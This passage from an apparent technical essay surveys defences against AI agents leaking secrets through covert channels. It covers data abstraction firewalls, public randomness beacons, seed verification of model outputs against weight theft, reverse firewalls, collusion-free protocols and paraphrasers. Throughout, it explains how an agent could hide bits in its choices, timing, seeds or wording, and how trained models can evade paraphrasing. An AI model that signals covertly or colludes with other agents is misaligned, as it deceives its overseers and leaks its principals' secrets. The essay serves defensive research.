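Some tasks need private data, but not in full detail. A travel agent has to know roughly where a trip starts, but not the traveller's street address. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data abstraction firewall" between an assistant and its user's records. A separate model rewrites each record before the assistant receives it, so that an address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and an age becomes "adult". The rewriting model never receives messages from outside, so outsiders can't manipulate it into revealing more.

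A second firewall converts each incoming message from an outside agent into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night and star rating, and ordinary software checks every value. Hotel names, which could contain any text, become labels such as "hotel_1". If an outside agent asks for details of the user's prescriptions, the firewall drops the request because there is no field for it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of privacy attacks that succeeded fell from about 85% to 10%, and the share of attempts to manipulate the assistant fell from 60% to 3%. In the travel tests they also tried each firewall alone:

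| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed fields for incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The average quality rating of the travel plans in the privacy tests rose from 8.07 to 8.42 out of 10, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant material to deal with. Reducing detail also stopped many more privacy attacks than filtering each item in or out. On a subset of the travel attacks, 67.3% of those targeting privacy succeeded against a version of AirGapAgent that passed relevant items in full, compared with 5.5% against the two firewalls.

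Most of the remaining privacy failures came from rules that allowed too much detail. For example, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Several vague facts can also identify a person together, but the firewall treats each one separately.

In these privacy attacks, an outsider tried to extract information in conversation, and another model judged whether the assistant had disclosed it. The tests did not look for signals hidden in the assistant's choices. Fixed fields would not prevent such signals here, because they apply to what the assistant receives, not what it sends. Data abstraction does help, since the assistant can't signal a street address it has never seen. Abstraction is less useful for a yes-or-no secret such as "the company is for sale", because no vaguer version hides the answer, so the firewall has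 to either block the fact or let it through.

### Costs and gaps

Canonicalisation appeared to have no downside in the routing experiment because the receiver was a program that used only two fields. The canonicaliser discarded the summary of every incident, which a human engineer might have wanted to read. Pandey and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover receivers who need free text. When an agent writes letters, negotiates or explains a diagnosis, a fixed form would discard most of what makes the text valuable. Abdelnabi and colleagues see the same limit for creative work and programming, where much of the content would not fit into predefined fields.

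A designer can add fields to recover some of the lost detail, but every field gives the agent another choice. A form with ten independent yes-or-no boxes has 1,024 versions and can carry up to 10 bits. The stronger guarantee holds only if the task facts determine the right answer in each box. For example, a box labelled "urgent" is harmless if a rule based on stock levels fills it in, but the agent could use it to signal if it chooses the answer itself.

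Keeping facts from an agent can lead it to make bad decisions. An agent that doesn't know about the sale may sign a three-year contract for crates that the company's buyer will not want. The directors could require short notice periods, but if they did so just before the sale, the suppliers might guess that a sale was coming. A permanent requirement would avoid this, but the company would lose the discounts that come with longer contracts.

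Even if a form can be filled in only one way, the agent can still signal by choosing when to send it. If the order can go out on any of the month's 20 working days, the choice of day can carry up to 4.3 bits, more than the original choice of supplier. The agent may also be able to send nothing, split one order into two, or keep submitting drafts that the program rejects. The 17 forms in the experiment included a rejection, so an unreadable message counted as an error, but sending nothing was not an option.

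The manufacturer can close most of these gaps if it also stops the agent from deciding whether and when to order. Its software could place one order on the first working day of every month, calculated from stock records at a fixed hour, whether or not the agent has finished its work. The manufacturer would then sometimes run out of crates in a busy month, or pay for crates it did not yet need.

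## Public randomness in place of the agent's choice

The manufacturer can settle ties between equal quotes by drawing lots instead of using a fixed rule, so that all eight suppliers have the same chance each time. The draw removes the signal only if the agent cannot influence it. Others also need a way to check the draw, because an agent that rolls its own die could report any result.

### Randomness beacons

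A *randomness beacon* is a public service that issues random values nobody could predict or choose. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983 to help people who distrust each other sign contracts at a distance. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests other uses, such as assigning court cases to judges and picking officials for financial audits.

NIST has run a randomness beacon since 2013, which publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the current design. It combines at least two random number generators, so one faulty generator does not spoil the result. Each value comes with a time, a digital signature and a *hash* of the previous entry. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can practically find two pieces of data with the same hash. If NIST changed an old entry, the later hashes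 would no longer match.

These features show where a value came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that NIST learnt it only at publication. The design therefore lets an operator occasionally add an unpredictable outside value, which proves that the operator could not have computed later entries before that value became available. Users can also combine two beacons. Each beacon publishes the hash of a secret number, which prevents it from changing the number, and reveals the number a minute later. The combined value is unpredictable if at least one beacon is honest. But the procedure stops if either beacon fails to reveal its number, so a dishonest operator may still be able to veto a result.

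The randomness beacon drand began as a research project at the Swiss university EPFL and became a public service in 2020. More than 20 independent organisations jointly run it, according to Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon*. Each holds a share of a secret key for BLS signatures, and each random value is the hash of a signature that a sufficiently large group of them produces together. A smaller group cannot compute the value early. Nobody can substitute another value, because each message has only one valid BLS signature, which anyone can check against the organisations' shared public key. If enough organisations colluded, they could learn future values but not change them.

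A *verifiable random function* lets the holder of a secret key turn any input into a random-looking output, with a proof that the output is correct. The key and the input together fix the output, so the holder cannot choose it. However, *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the holder knows the output in advance, and that anyone who can influence the input may be able to try many inputs and submit the most favourable.

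### Drawing a supplier

For the crates, a draw could work like this:

1. The manufacturer's software collects the quotes, lists every supplier that meets the three rules, and numbers them from 0 to 7 in alphabetical order.
2. It publishes a hash of the list, together with the rule for the draw and the beacon value that will decide it, such as NIST's value for noon the next day.
3. At noon, it divides the beacon value by 8. The remainder is the winner's number.
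4. It publishes the list, so anyone can check the hash and repeat the division.

All eight remainders are equally likely because 8 is a power of two. With seven suppliers, the choice would be slightly biased, by less than 2⁻¹²⁸ according to Kelsey and colleagues' formula.

Write L for the list, R for the beacon value and A for the winner. L and R determine A, and R has nothing to do with the secret S, so

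I(S; L, R, A) = I(S; L)

The draw itself leaks nothing. Anything an observer learns about the sale must come from the list.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, was drawing lots in public before either beacon existed. Every year it picks ten voting members of its nominations committee from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the method. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers, then name future events that will decide the draw, preferably government lotteries. Once the winning numbers are out, anyone can repeat the calculation that selects the members.

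### What each step protects

A correct draw from an incomplete list passes every check. This problem affects NoCherry, a protocol from *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) that lets the owner of a private dataset prove that it picked a sample at random. The proof covers only the items that the owner listed, so somebody else has to establish whether any are missing. Omissions are easier to detect in the crate suppliers' case, since each supplier can look for its own name on the list.

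The agent should not compile the list, because the published list could then leak more than the original choice of supplier, which carried at most 3 bits. The agent could list any of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight suppliers, which could carry almost 8 bits. Even if it had to include all eight, it could arrange them in 40,320 orders, which could carry about 15.3 bits. Software that selects suppliers by fixed rules and sorts their names prevents the agent from choosing either the subset or the order. But if eligibility depends on the agent's judgement, for example of a supplier's reliability, that judgement can still carry a signal.

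It is just as important to fix the list before the beacon value appears, because an agent that already knew the value could add or move an entry to make its preferred supplier win. In NoCherry, the owner registers the list with several independent servers, and the deciding drand value comes out two rounds after the one in which the owner signs the list. A round lasts three seconds. A server must reject any list that arrives less than a second before the deciding value is due. If the auditors require receipts from all the servers, one honest server is enough to prevent backdating.

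An agent could also register many lists and reveal only the one with the result it wants. If it registers eight versions, each with an independent draw, the chance that at least one picks a particular supplier is 66%. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if a dishonest dataset owner has ten bad items among 1,000 and auditors inspect a random tenth, the owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw and 88% of the time with the best of five. NoCherry therefore allows only one list per name agreed in advance, which for the manufacturer might be "crates, March". The auditors check directly with the servers which list was registered, so the owner cannot discard an unfavourable draw without their knowledge.

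The rules also have to cover problems. Kelsey and colleagues want users to specify beforehand what they will do if the beacon misses its slot, since someone who decides afterwards may be choosing between two known results. Eastlake advises leaving disputed volunteers on the list and skipping any who are drawn and turn out to be ineligible. Deleting a name after publication would renumber the others and could change every selection.

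Skipping creates a smaller problem. The beacon value is public, so the suppliers can work out who should have won and notice if someone else gets the order. An agent that can skip the first winner, or cancel the order after the draw, could signal up to 1 bit by choosing whether to do so, as Lampson's service could by refusing a bill. The manufacturer's software should therefore place the order itself, and skip a supplier only for a reason outside the agent's control, such as the supplier's withdrawal.

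### Withholding in Ethereum

Refusal is a greater problem when someone who helps produce the random value can refuse after seeing the result. The best-documented case is in Ethereum, a blockchain that divides time into *epochs* of 32 slots. In each slot, one participant may propose a block of transactions. Each block mixes a new number into a shared random value called RANDAO, and the value at the end of an epoch determines who proposes blocks in a later one. The number comes from the proposer's digital signature, which has only one valid form. As *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains, the proposer can therefore choose only whether to publish the block or withhold it.

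That choice is enough to bias the result. The proposer in the last slot can compute the final value with and without their own block and pick the one they prefer. Someone who controls the last two slots can choose from four values, and someone who controls the last k can choose from 2ᵏ. If half of the possible values would suit them, controlling the last slot raises their chance of getting one from 50% to 75%, and controlling the last two raises it to 94%. *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) calls this a "last revealer attack".

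A proposer who withholds a block loses whatever the block would have earned. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates when withholding is still profitable. The incentive to withhold grows if part of the lost reward carries over to the next block, or if several consecutive blocks are worth more together than separately. In the paper's models, large enough penalties for skipping slots near the end of an epoch make honest behaviour approximately optimal again.

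Penalties would be less reliable against a sender who values the message more than the fine. A simpler solution for the manufacturer is to use a beacon to which the agent contributes nothing. Beacons like drand also resist withholding by their own members. Any sufficiently large group of members produces the same signature, so members who stay silent cannot change the value, although enough of them could stop the beacon.

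### Recorded seeds for written text

The manufacturer can list eight suppliers, but not every acceptable letter to a supplier. However, generating text with a language model already involves random selection. The model produces text in *tokens* (words or parts of words). At each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

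Suppose the model gives "crates" a 60% probability of being the next word, "boxes" 30% and "cases" 10%. The software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "crates" if it is below 0.6, "boxes" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "cases" if it is higher. All the random numbers come from a *seed*, a short starting value. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the draw and check whether the server sent the text the model should have produced.

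In November 2025, some of the researchers behind *DiFR* (2025), a method of checking whether a provider is running a model correctly, reported testing this idea as a defence against theft. They assumed that an intruder had taken over a server and wanted to smuggle out the model's *weights*, the learnt numbers that make it work, by hiding them in replies to users. The defender logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate trusted server then checks a random subset of the replies, and the intruder cannot predict which ones.

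The trusted server takes the logged reply as given and checks each token against the text before it. Regenerating the whole reply would be slower, and one different word would change everything after it. The server needs to check only a small random sample of replies. If the intruder had altered 1% of them, a sample of 460 would include at least one altered reply with 99% probability.

### Why honest runs differ

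Even honest servers do not reproduce each other's text perfectly. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its design and on how many requests it is handling at once. The rounding differences seldom affect the text, but if the random number is 0.8999999, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the chosen word from "boxes" to "cases".

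In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens came out the same. The verifier has to accept a different token if rounding could plausibly explain the difference. Where it would accept more than one token, a tampered server can choose among them. The researchers therefore used the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens at each position as an upper limit on the number of bits an intruder could send there.

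They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the replies could have carried without it. If a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take at least 200 days instead of one. This is a worst case, in which the intruder's accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities.

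The false-positive rate, which counts only honest tokens that the verifier classed as "dangerous", was below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a 500-token reply could have almost a 5% chance of containing a false alarm. The researchers also allowed up to 0.5% of tokens to fall into a milder "suspicious" class. An operator would therefore need to look for patterns across many replies instead of blocking each one that contained an odd token.

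### A tampered server and a revealing model

Even at 0.5%, a 500-token letter could carry about 40 bits, far more than it takes to reveal a pending sale.

A more basic limitation is that the verifier compares the server with a trusted copy of the same model, so it can catch a tampered server but not a model that learnt to signal during training. Suppose the purchasing agent has learnt to favour short-notice suppliers once it has read about a sale. Given the same mailbox and seed, the trusted copy will favour them too, and the outputs will match.

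Publishing the seed can even make such a leak worse. The agent that picks short notice 75% of the time when a sale is pending and 25% otherwise leaks about 0.19 bits per order if both cases are equally likely. Suppose the software picks a short-notice supplier whenever a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is below the agent's probability, and the supplier can compute that number from the published seed. If the number is between 0.25 and 0.75, which happens half the time, the agent picks short notice only when a sale is pending, so the supplier learns whether one is. Otherwise, the supplier learns nothing from the order. The average leak rises to 0.5 bits per order.

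The crate draw avoids this problem because its odds are the same whatever the agent has read. A public random value can replace the agent's choice, but it cannot remove the signal from a choice whose odds depend on the secret.

### Who may set the seed

The researchers' guarantee holds only if the intruder controls neither the log nor the trusted server. The log has to contain every message exactly as it left the building. The server has to run code that no one has tampered with, and must not give the weights another way out. The guarantee doesn't cover side channels such as the timing of replies. A company could make it unpredictable which replies will be checked by selecting them with a beacon value that is published only after the replies are in the log.

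A server that can pick its own seed could try many and send whichever reply suits it. That reply would still pass the check, because the model really does produce it from that seed. By trying 1,024 seeds, the server could hide up to 10 bits in one reply. The seed should therefore come from a trusted generator and be tied to a single request, and the operator should limit and log any retries. Users should not set the seed either, since one of them may be the receiver.

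Short outputs are hard to check individually. The version of DiFR that needs only the text and the seed reliably detects misconfigured models in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but its result applies to the whole batch, which is much longer than an order for crates. A second version, which also uses the model's activations, can detect some subtle changes from a single token, but the provider has to supply more data.

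### Making inference repeatable

If the calculation were exactly repeatable, the verifier could accept only one token at each position, and a tampered server would have no choice left. *Deterministic inference* is meant to make the calculation repeatable. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in output to changes in the number of requests a server processes together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's modified software produced identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but cut the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

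Other developers have tried to limit the slowdown to the requests that need repeatable output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request slowed down every request in the same batch and reduced total output by 56%. LLM-42 instead runs everything at full speed, then checks only the requests that must be repeatable and redoes them if necessary. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to keep them the same shape, so that most of the faster ordinary software gives repeatable results.

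Output that is repeatable in one test may not be repeatable in another. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if the same prompt and random seed always give bit-for-bit identical results, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed at least some comparisons in every kind of test.

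One of these tests closely resembles the trusted server's task. It checks whether a model calculates the same scores when it writes a text token by token as when it processes that text in one pass. With Gemma, the best configuration matched in 192 of 384 comparisons, and each of the others matched in five or fewer. A mismatch means only that the scores differ somewhere, so the model might still pick the same token, but the verifier would have to allow for rounding differences.

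Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support it with computer-checked proofs. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's and than either program's ordinary mode. The guarantee applies to a fixed model on a fixed hardware and software configuration, so the rounding problem would return if the trusted server had different graphics processors.

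## Rerandomising outputs on the way to the receiver

Rerandomisation happens after the agent acts, whereas a public draw works only if somebody can list the options beforehand. A separate machine replaces the agent's output with a random one that is equally valid, so the receiver gets a usable output but never sees the one the agent chose.

Cryptographers call such a machine a *reverse firewall*. It protects users from their own computer, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from the outside world. It sits between the computer and the network and may change any message in either direction. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proposed it in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015) as a defence against the kind of tampering that Edward Snowden's documents had revealed.

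### How to refresh an encrypted message

The simplest case uses a form of public-key encryption due to Taher ElGamal. All calculations are modulo a prime number. The receiver keeps a number x secret and publishes two others, g and h = gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender's computer draws a random number r and sends the pair

(gʳ, hʳm)

The receiver raises the first number to the power x, which gives hʳ, and divides the second number by the result to recover m. Every r gives a different valid pair, so a dishonest computer could signal through its choice of r. To prevent this, the firewall draws its own random number s and multiplies the pair by gˢ and hˢ:

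(gʳ⁺ˢ, hʳ⁺ˢm)

This is another valid encryption of the same message. For example, with the prime 23, g = 2 and x = 3, h is 8 and every message has 11 encryptions, so the choice among them could carry up to 3.5 bits. If the computer encrypts the message 3 with r = 2, it sends (4, 8). If the firewall then draws s = 4, it changes the pair to (18, 16), which the receiver also decrypts to 3. The firewall is equally likely to draw any of 11 values of s, so the outgoing pair is equally likely to be any of the 11 encryptions, whatever r the computer chose.

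The firewall needs only the public values g and h, and the message stays hidden from it. Refreshing the pair does not change the message, so if the computer encrypts a secret instead of the intended text, the receiver will read the secret.

### Three requirements

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define a good reverse firewall for any *protocol*, meaning an agreed sequence of messages between parties. It has to meet three requirements:

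1. If the computer works properly, the protocol still does its job with the firewall in place.
2. The protocol keeps its security guarantees however the computer behaves.
3. The computer cannot leak any information to the outside world through the firewall.

A guessing game like those of Bellare and colleagues defines the third requirement precisely. An attacker supplies a tampered program, sees the firewall's output and guesses whether it came from that program or an honest one. The firewall meets the requirement if no practical attacker does noticeably better than chance, so the attacker cannot even learn whether the tampering succeeded.

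The firewall shares no secrets with the user. It sees only the messages and public values, as the network does, and the protocol must already be secure without it when the user's computer is honest. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz explain in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* that a corrupted firewall is therefore no worse than a hostile network. The protocol should withstand both, provided it is secure against attackers who alter messages. A user can also chain several firewalls from different suppliers, and only one of them needs to be honest if the computer is not.

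Some firewalls work only against a tampered computer that still does its job. Dodis and colleagues call such corruptions "technically legal" and say that they include essentially all those considered in earlier research. They are like an agent whose every action complies with policy. Bellare and colleagues' theorem on unique ciphertexts also assumes that the tampered computer still does its job. A stronger firewall also handles a computer that breaks the rules. For example, it can replace a malformed message with random numbers.

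Rerandomising outgoing messages is not always enough. A tampered computer could behave correctly except when it receives one particular message out of an enormous number, so ordinary tests would almost never expose it. An accomplice who knew that message could send it to trigger the misbehaviour. In one protocol, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz have the firewall rerandomise incoming messages too, which makes the trigger very unlikely to arrive intact.

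### What the general result covers

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz prove that a designer can convert any protocol into one that does the same job and allows every party a leak-proof firewall. The parties first exchange public keys, which takes at most one extra broadcast message each, and then encrypt everything they send. Each party's firewall rerandomises that party's keys and encrypted messages. A party that runs into trouble sends an encrypted failure notice and continues to the end, because an observer would notice if it stopped early.

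The guarantee holds only against eavesdroppers. It would stop the agent from using a crate order to signal to somebody who taps the manufacturer's network, but the supplier decrypts the order and sees whatever the agent chose to put in it. The conversion can also interfere with other protections, since a firewall cannot examine the contents of messages it cannot decrypt.

Whether a firewall can prevent leaks to the other party depends on the task. In a *commitment*, a sender fixes a value now and reveals it later, as with a sealed bid. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can stop the sender's computer from leaking information to the receiver through that value. A commitment is meant to deliver a value the sender chose, so a firewall that removed the choice would break the protocol. The same problem arises with a purchase order that names one of several suppliers.

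In their main example, which is a more favourable case, a bank has a secret formula for credit scores and a customer has a secret income. The two compute the score together so that the customer learns only the score and the bank learns nothing. A firewall can stop the customer's computer from leaking anything, even to the bank, because the bank isn't supposed to learn anything the customer chooses. The bank's protection against the customer is weaker and holds only if the bank's tampered computer still does its part of the computation correctly.

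Public-key encryption is slow, so for long messages software normally uses it to send a short random key and encrypts the message itself with a faster cipher. Dodis and colleagues show that rerandomising the encrypted key doesn't help, because a tampered computer may have picked a key that the attacker already knows. To replace this key with another, a firewall would need the message to be encrypted with a cipher as slow as public-key encryption.

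Dodis and colleagues have the sender and receiver choose the key jointly. In the simplest such exchange, the party that sends its value last can try many values until it gets a key it likes, much as the last proposer in an Ethereum epoch can influence the random value. They therefore make that party commit to its value before it sees the other's. Their strongest version, which withstands attackers who alter messages, takes four messages and a small, fixed number of slow operations.

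### A login token and its browser

ECDSA signatures are harder to refresh than ElGamal messages. Without the signing key, an outsider who has one valid signature for a text can turn it into only one other. In True2F, their design for login tokens, Dauterman and colleagues therefore made the browser a firewall that takes part in the signing:

1. The browser draws a random number v and sends the token a hash that commits it to v.
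2. The token draws its own random number w and sends gʷ, from which nobody can practically work out w.
3. The browser reveals v. The token checks it against the hash and signs with k = v + w.
4. The browser calculates gᵏ from gʷ and v, and rejects any signature not made with k.
5. The browser tosses a coin to decide whether to send this signature or the other one that anybody can derive from it.

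The token has to fix w before it receives v, and the browser has to fix v before it receives gʷ, so neither can steer k if the other is honest. The browser never learns k, so it can't use k to calculate the signing key. The website receives an ordinary ECDSA signature and doesn't need to change its software.

A token could also signal through the other values it sends. When a user registers with a website, the token creates a new public key for that site, and True2F lets the browser check that this key is the only correct one. Each login also includes a counter, which helps websites notice if somebody has copied the token. Many tokens use one counter for all websites, so sites that share their counter values can sometimes recognise the same user. True2F keeps up to 100 separate counters, and the browser keeps its own copy to check them.

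Dauterman and colleagues ran True2F on a token that Google employees used. The token needed 57 milliseconds for a login, compared with 23 without the protection. Measured from the web page's request to the reply, a login took 171 milliseconds instead of 147, a 16% increase that few users would notice.

The main remaining channels are timing and refusal. The browser could hide delays by always taking a fixed time, such as five seconds, though users would notice that. A token that fails at a chosen moment can leak about log₂(T + 1) bits over T logins, or about 10 bits for 1,000 logins. Dauterman and colleagues advise users to throw a token away the first time it fails. The browser also can't detect a hidden radio transmitter inside the token.

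### Proofs that hide their witness

A zero-knowledge proof should hide its witness even if the prover's computer is compromised. Suppose a school wants to prove that it has a three-day exam timetable without clashes, but without revealing the timetable, which is the witness. Its computer shuffles the names of the days and seals each subject's renamed day in an envelope. An inspector picks two subjects that share a pupil, opens their envelopes and checks that the days differ. After enough rounds, each with a new shuffle, the inspector can be confident that there are no clashes.

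An honest computer reveals only two random, different days in each round, but a dishonest one could choose the shuffles so that the revealed days carry a signal. To prevent this, a firewall would have to shuffle the days again without opening the envelopes. This is impossible with paper, but suitable encryption allows it, just as it lets the ElGamal firewall refresh a message it can't read. The inspector then sees two random days regardless of how the computer shuffled them or which valid timetable it used.

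Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz trace this idea to *divertible* proofs, in which a go-between rerandomises both sides' messages without either side being able to tell. Burmester and others had shown that such proofs exist for every claim in NP, the class of claims whose witnesses a computer can check quickly, so all these claims have zero-knowledge proofs with reverse firewalls. For such proofs, a firewall preserves security exactly when it prevents leaks.

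The guarantee holds only if the dishonest computer keeps producing valid proofs. The firewall doesn't have the witness, so it can't repair an invalid proof, and the computer can still signal by sending one.

### Players who are not supposed to talk

A reverse firewall protects one party from their own computer. *Collusion-free protocols* deal with several dishonest parties who want to help each other, such as two poker players who would like to compare cards. Most cryptography assumes that such players can talk anyway. But if they are in separate rooms without phones, a protocol for playing poker over a network could give them a way to communicate.

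*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) compares the real game with an ideal one in which each player sits in a cage that blocks all communication except with a trusted dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can achieve no more with it than they could in the ideal game. They may agree on a strategy beforehand and share information afterwards, but they cannot use the protocol's messages to coordinate during play.

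Secure protocols need random numbers, and earlier research had shown that hidden messages in random-looking data can be impossible to detect. Lepinski and colleagues show that such messages can still be prevented. As in their work on zero-knowledge proofs, they confine the random numbers to a set-up phase, which here ends before anyone has seen a card. After that, each move has exactly one acceptable message, so the method, like canonicalisation, removes choice rather than adding randomness.

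The assumptions are demanding. During the preparation, the players exchange sealed physical envelopes to ensure that no accomplice knows another player's secret key. At least one player must be honest. Once play starts, players may communicate only through messages that go to everybody. The game must be finite and its moves public. Poker qualifies if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. Lepinski and colleagues show that if the others see only how many, no collusion-free version exists, even with envelopes.

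Physical envelopes are poorly suited to computers, and Alwen, shelat and Visconti note in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that someone would have to control their marks, delivery times and even temperature. They instead route all messages through a *mediator* that rerandomises them, so that hidden signals are lost. Unlike a reverse firewall, the mediator handles everybody's messages, and the protocol cannot run without it. But the players rely on it only to prevent collusion. If the mediator is dishonest, the protocol still protects their privacy and gives correct results, provided the mediator passed on everyone's keys honestly at the start.

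Their constructions covered commitments and zero-knowledge proofs between two parties. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues extended the approach to any joint computation by any number of parties. Each player and the mediator jointly compute the player's next message, and the other players receive only fresh commitments to it. If someone drops out, the mediator continues with dummy messages. The others learn at the end that somebody dropped out, but not who or when, so dropping out can convey only one bit. In the earlier version, a player could also signal by choosing which round to leave in.

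They describe a real auction, at an Israeli health fund, where this could work. The bidders, all insurance companies, sat in separate rooms after a search for phones, and an auctioneer walked from room to room collecting bids. A server could have done the auctioneer's job.

Isolation of this kind is rare, and a small leak can undermine the guarantee. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) describes a protocol that is collusion-free when the players have no other contact. If they can exchange even a short password by other means, they can use it to pass a message twice as long through the mediator. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which the protocol gives players with some outside contact no further means of colluding. *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) meets this standard with trusted hardware and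 public messages instead of a mediator. Its guarantee fails if a player drops out, so the paper adds a deposit that makes dropping out unprofitable.

None of these protocols removes signals from the moves themselves. If the FCC had run its 1996 auction through a perfect mediator, USWest could still have bid $313,378 for Waterloo, and the protocol would have correctly delivered that number. Preventing that signal required changing the auction's rules. Similarly, in a marketplace where AI agents submit bids or offers, a mediator could remove signals from the messages around an offer but not from the offer itself.

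### Paraphrase

The nearest equivalent of a reverse firewall for ordinary language is a *paraphraser*, a trusted model that rewrites each message in its own words before the receiver sees it. If an agent signals by choosing between "crates" and "boxes", a paraphraser that chooses between them independently will remove the signal.

An ideal paraphraser would take only the meaning from the agent's draft and choose everything else at random. Write M for the meaning and X for the rewritten text. Then, for any private state S,

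I(S; X) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ H(M)

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) prove a limit of this type in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. Their *semantic entropy*, H(M), is the uncertainty about a message's meaning, as opposed to its wording. Rewriting that preserves the meaning does not remove information hidden in the choice of meaning.

Suppose the purchasing agent's email to a supplier may include any of four harmless facts, such as the opening hours of the loading bay. The agent can choose which facts to include and in what order, which gives 65 possibilities and lets it signal up to 6 bits. A paraphraser that shuffles the facts reduces this to 16 possibilities, or 4 bits. To remove more of the signal, it would have to add or drop facts, and it may have no information about which ones the supplier needs. If the email also names a product that the agent chose from several equally good ones,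 the paraphraser leaves that choice unchanged too.

Even the order of items can matter. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent whose task order depends on events the overseer can't see. The overseer can't tell whether the order is necessary or a signal, and changing it might spoil the work. They add that rewriting takes time and often makes agents worse at their tasks. If the paraphraser changes the meaning, the agents may also have different accounts of their conversation.

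Real paraphrasers fall short of the ideal. A rewrite may keep the draft's tone, such as formal or friendly, and a receiver can get information from that tone. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with language models that neither passive monitoring nor paraphrasing fully prevented hidden communication. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that signals in a text's ideas survive ordinary paraphrase better than signals in its keywords, though a paraphraser designed to vary the ideas as well is an effective countermeasure.

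Training can adapt an agent to the defence. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), Mathew and colleagues showed that two models trained against a paraphraser could still pass hidden signals. The roadmap, which is about models' written reasoning, suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would not survive the second. It also argues that paraphrasing during training encourages intelligible writing, because the paraphraser will probably garble any private shorthand and the model will then do worse.

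A paraphraser also requires more trust than a reverse firewall. Whoever runs it can see everything the agent wrote, and it can make mistakes that nobody notices, such as turning "within 14 days" into "in about two weeks". Using several reverse firewalls in a row does no harm because each one leaves the content unchanged, but the errors of successive paraphrasers add up. If each has a 2% chance of changing an important fact, five in a row have almost a 10% chance of changing at least one.

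### When the equivalents are known

An equation determines whether a signature is valid for a given text, and a similar rule defines all the encryptions of a message. Designers therefore know every equivalent output and how likely an honest machine is to pick each one. They can prove that a rerandomised output has exactly the same probabilities as an honest machine's output, or that no practical test can distinguish the two.

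No equation determines whether two sentences mean the same thing, and people who agree about the facts may disagree about which differences in tone matter. "The crates arrived late" and "Your crates arrived late again" report the same delivery, but the second is a complaint. A paraphraser that swaps one for the other may offend the supplier, but if it preserves the difference, an agent could use that difference to signal.

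Some outputs can be only partly rerandomised. If a program contains ten functions that work in any order, the agent that writes it can arrange them in about 3.6 million ways, so their order could carry almost 22 bits. A simple tool can shuffle the functions and rename the variables without changing what the program does. But the agent may also have chosen among several methods of solving the problem. A tool that replaced the method would have to write a new program and show that it behaved the same way as the original, and no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

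Actions are harder still to replace, because they have consequences as well as meanings. The crate suppliers are an exception, because the manufacturer has decided in advance that eight quotes are interchangeable. Replacing the agent's pick with a random one of the eight would amount to the public draw, and the agent's pick would no longer matter. But when an agent books a call for Tuesday at ten, a machine that sees only the booking might move it to Thursday at ten because that slot looks just as good in the calendar, even if the consultant has mentioned being tired on Thursdays.
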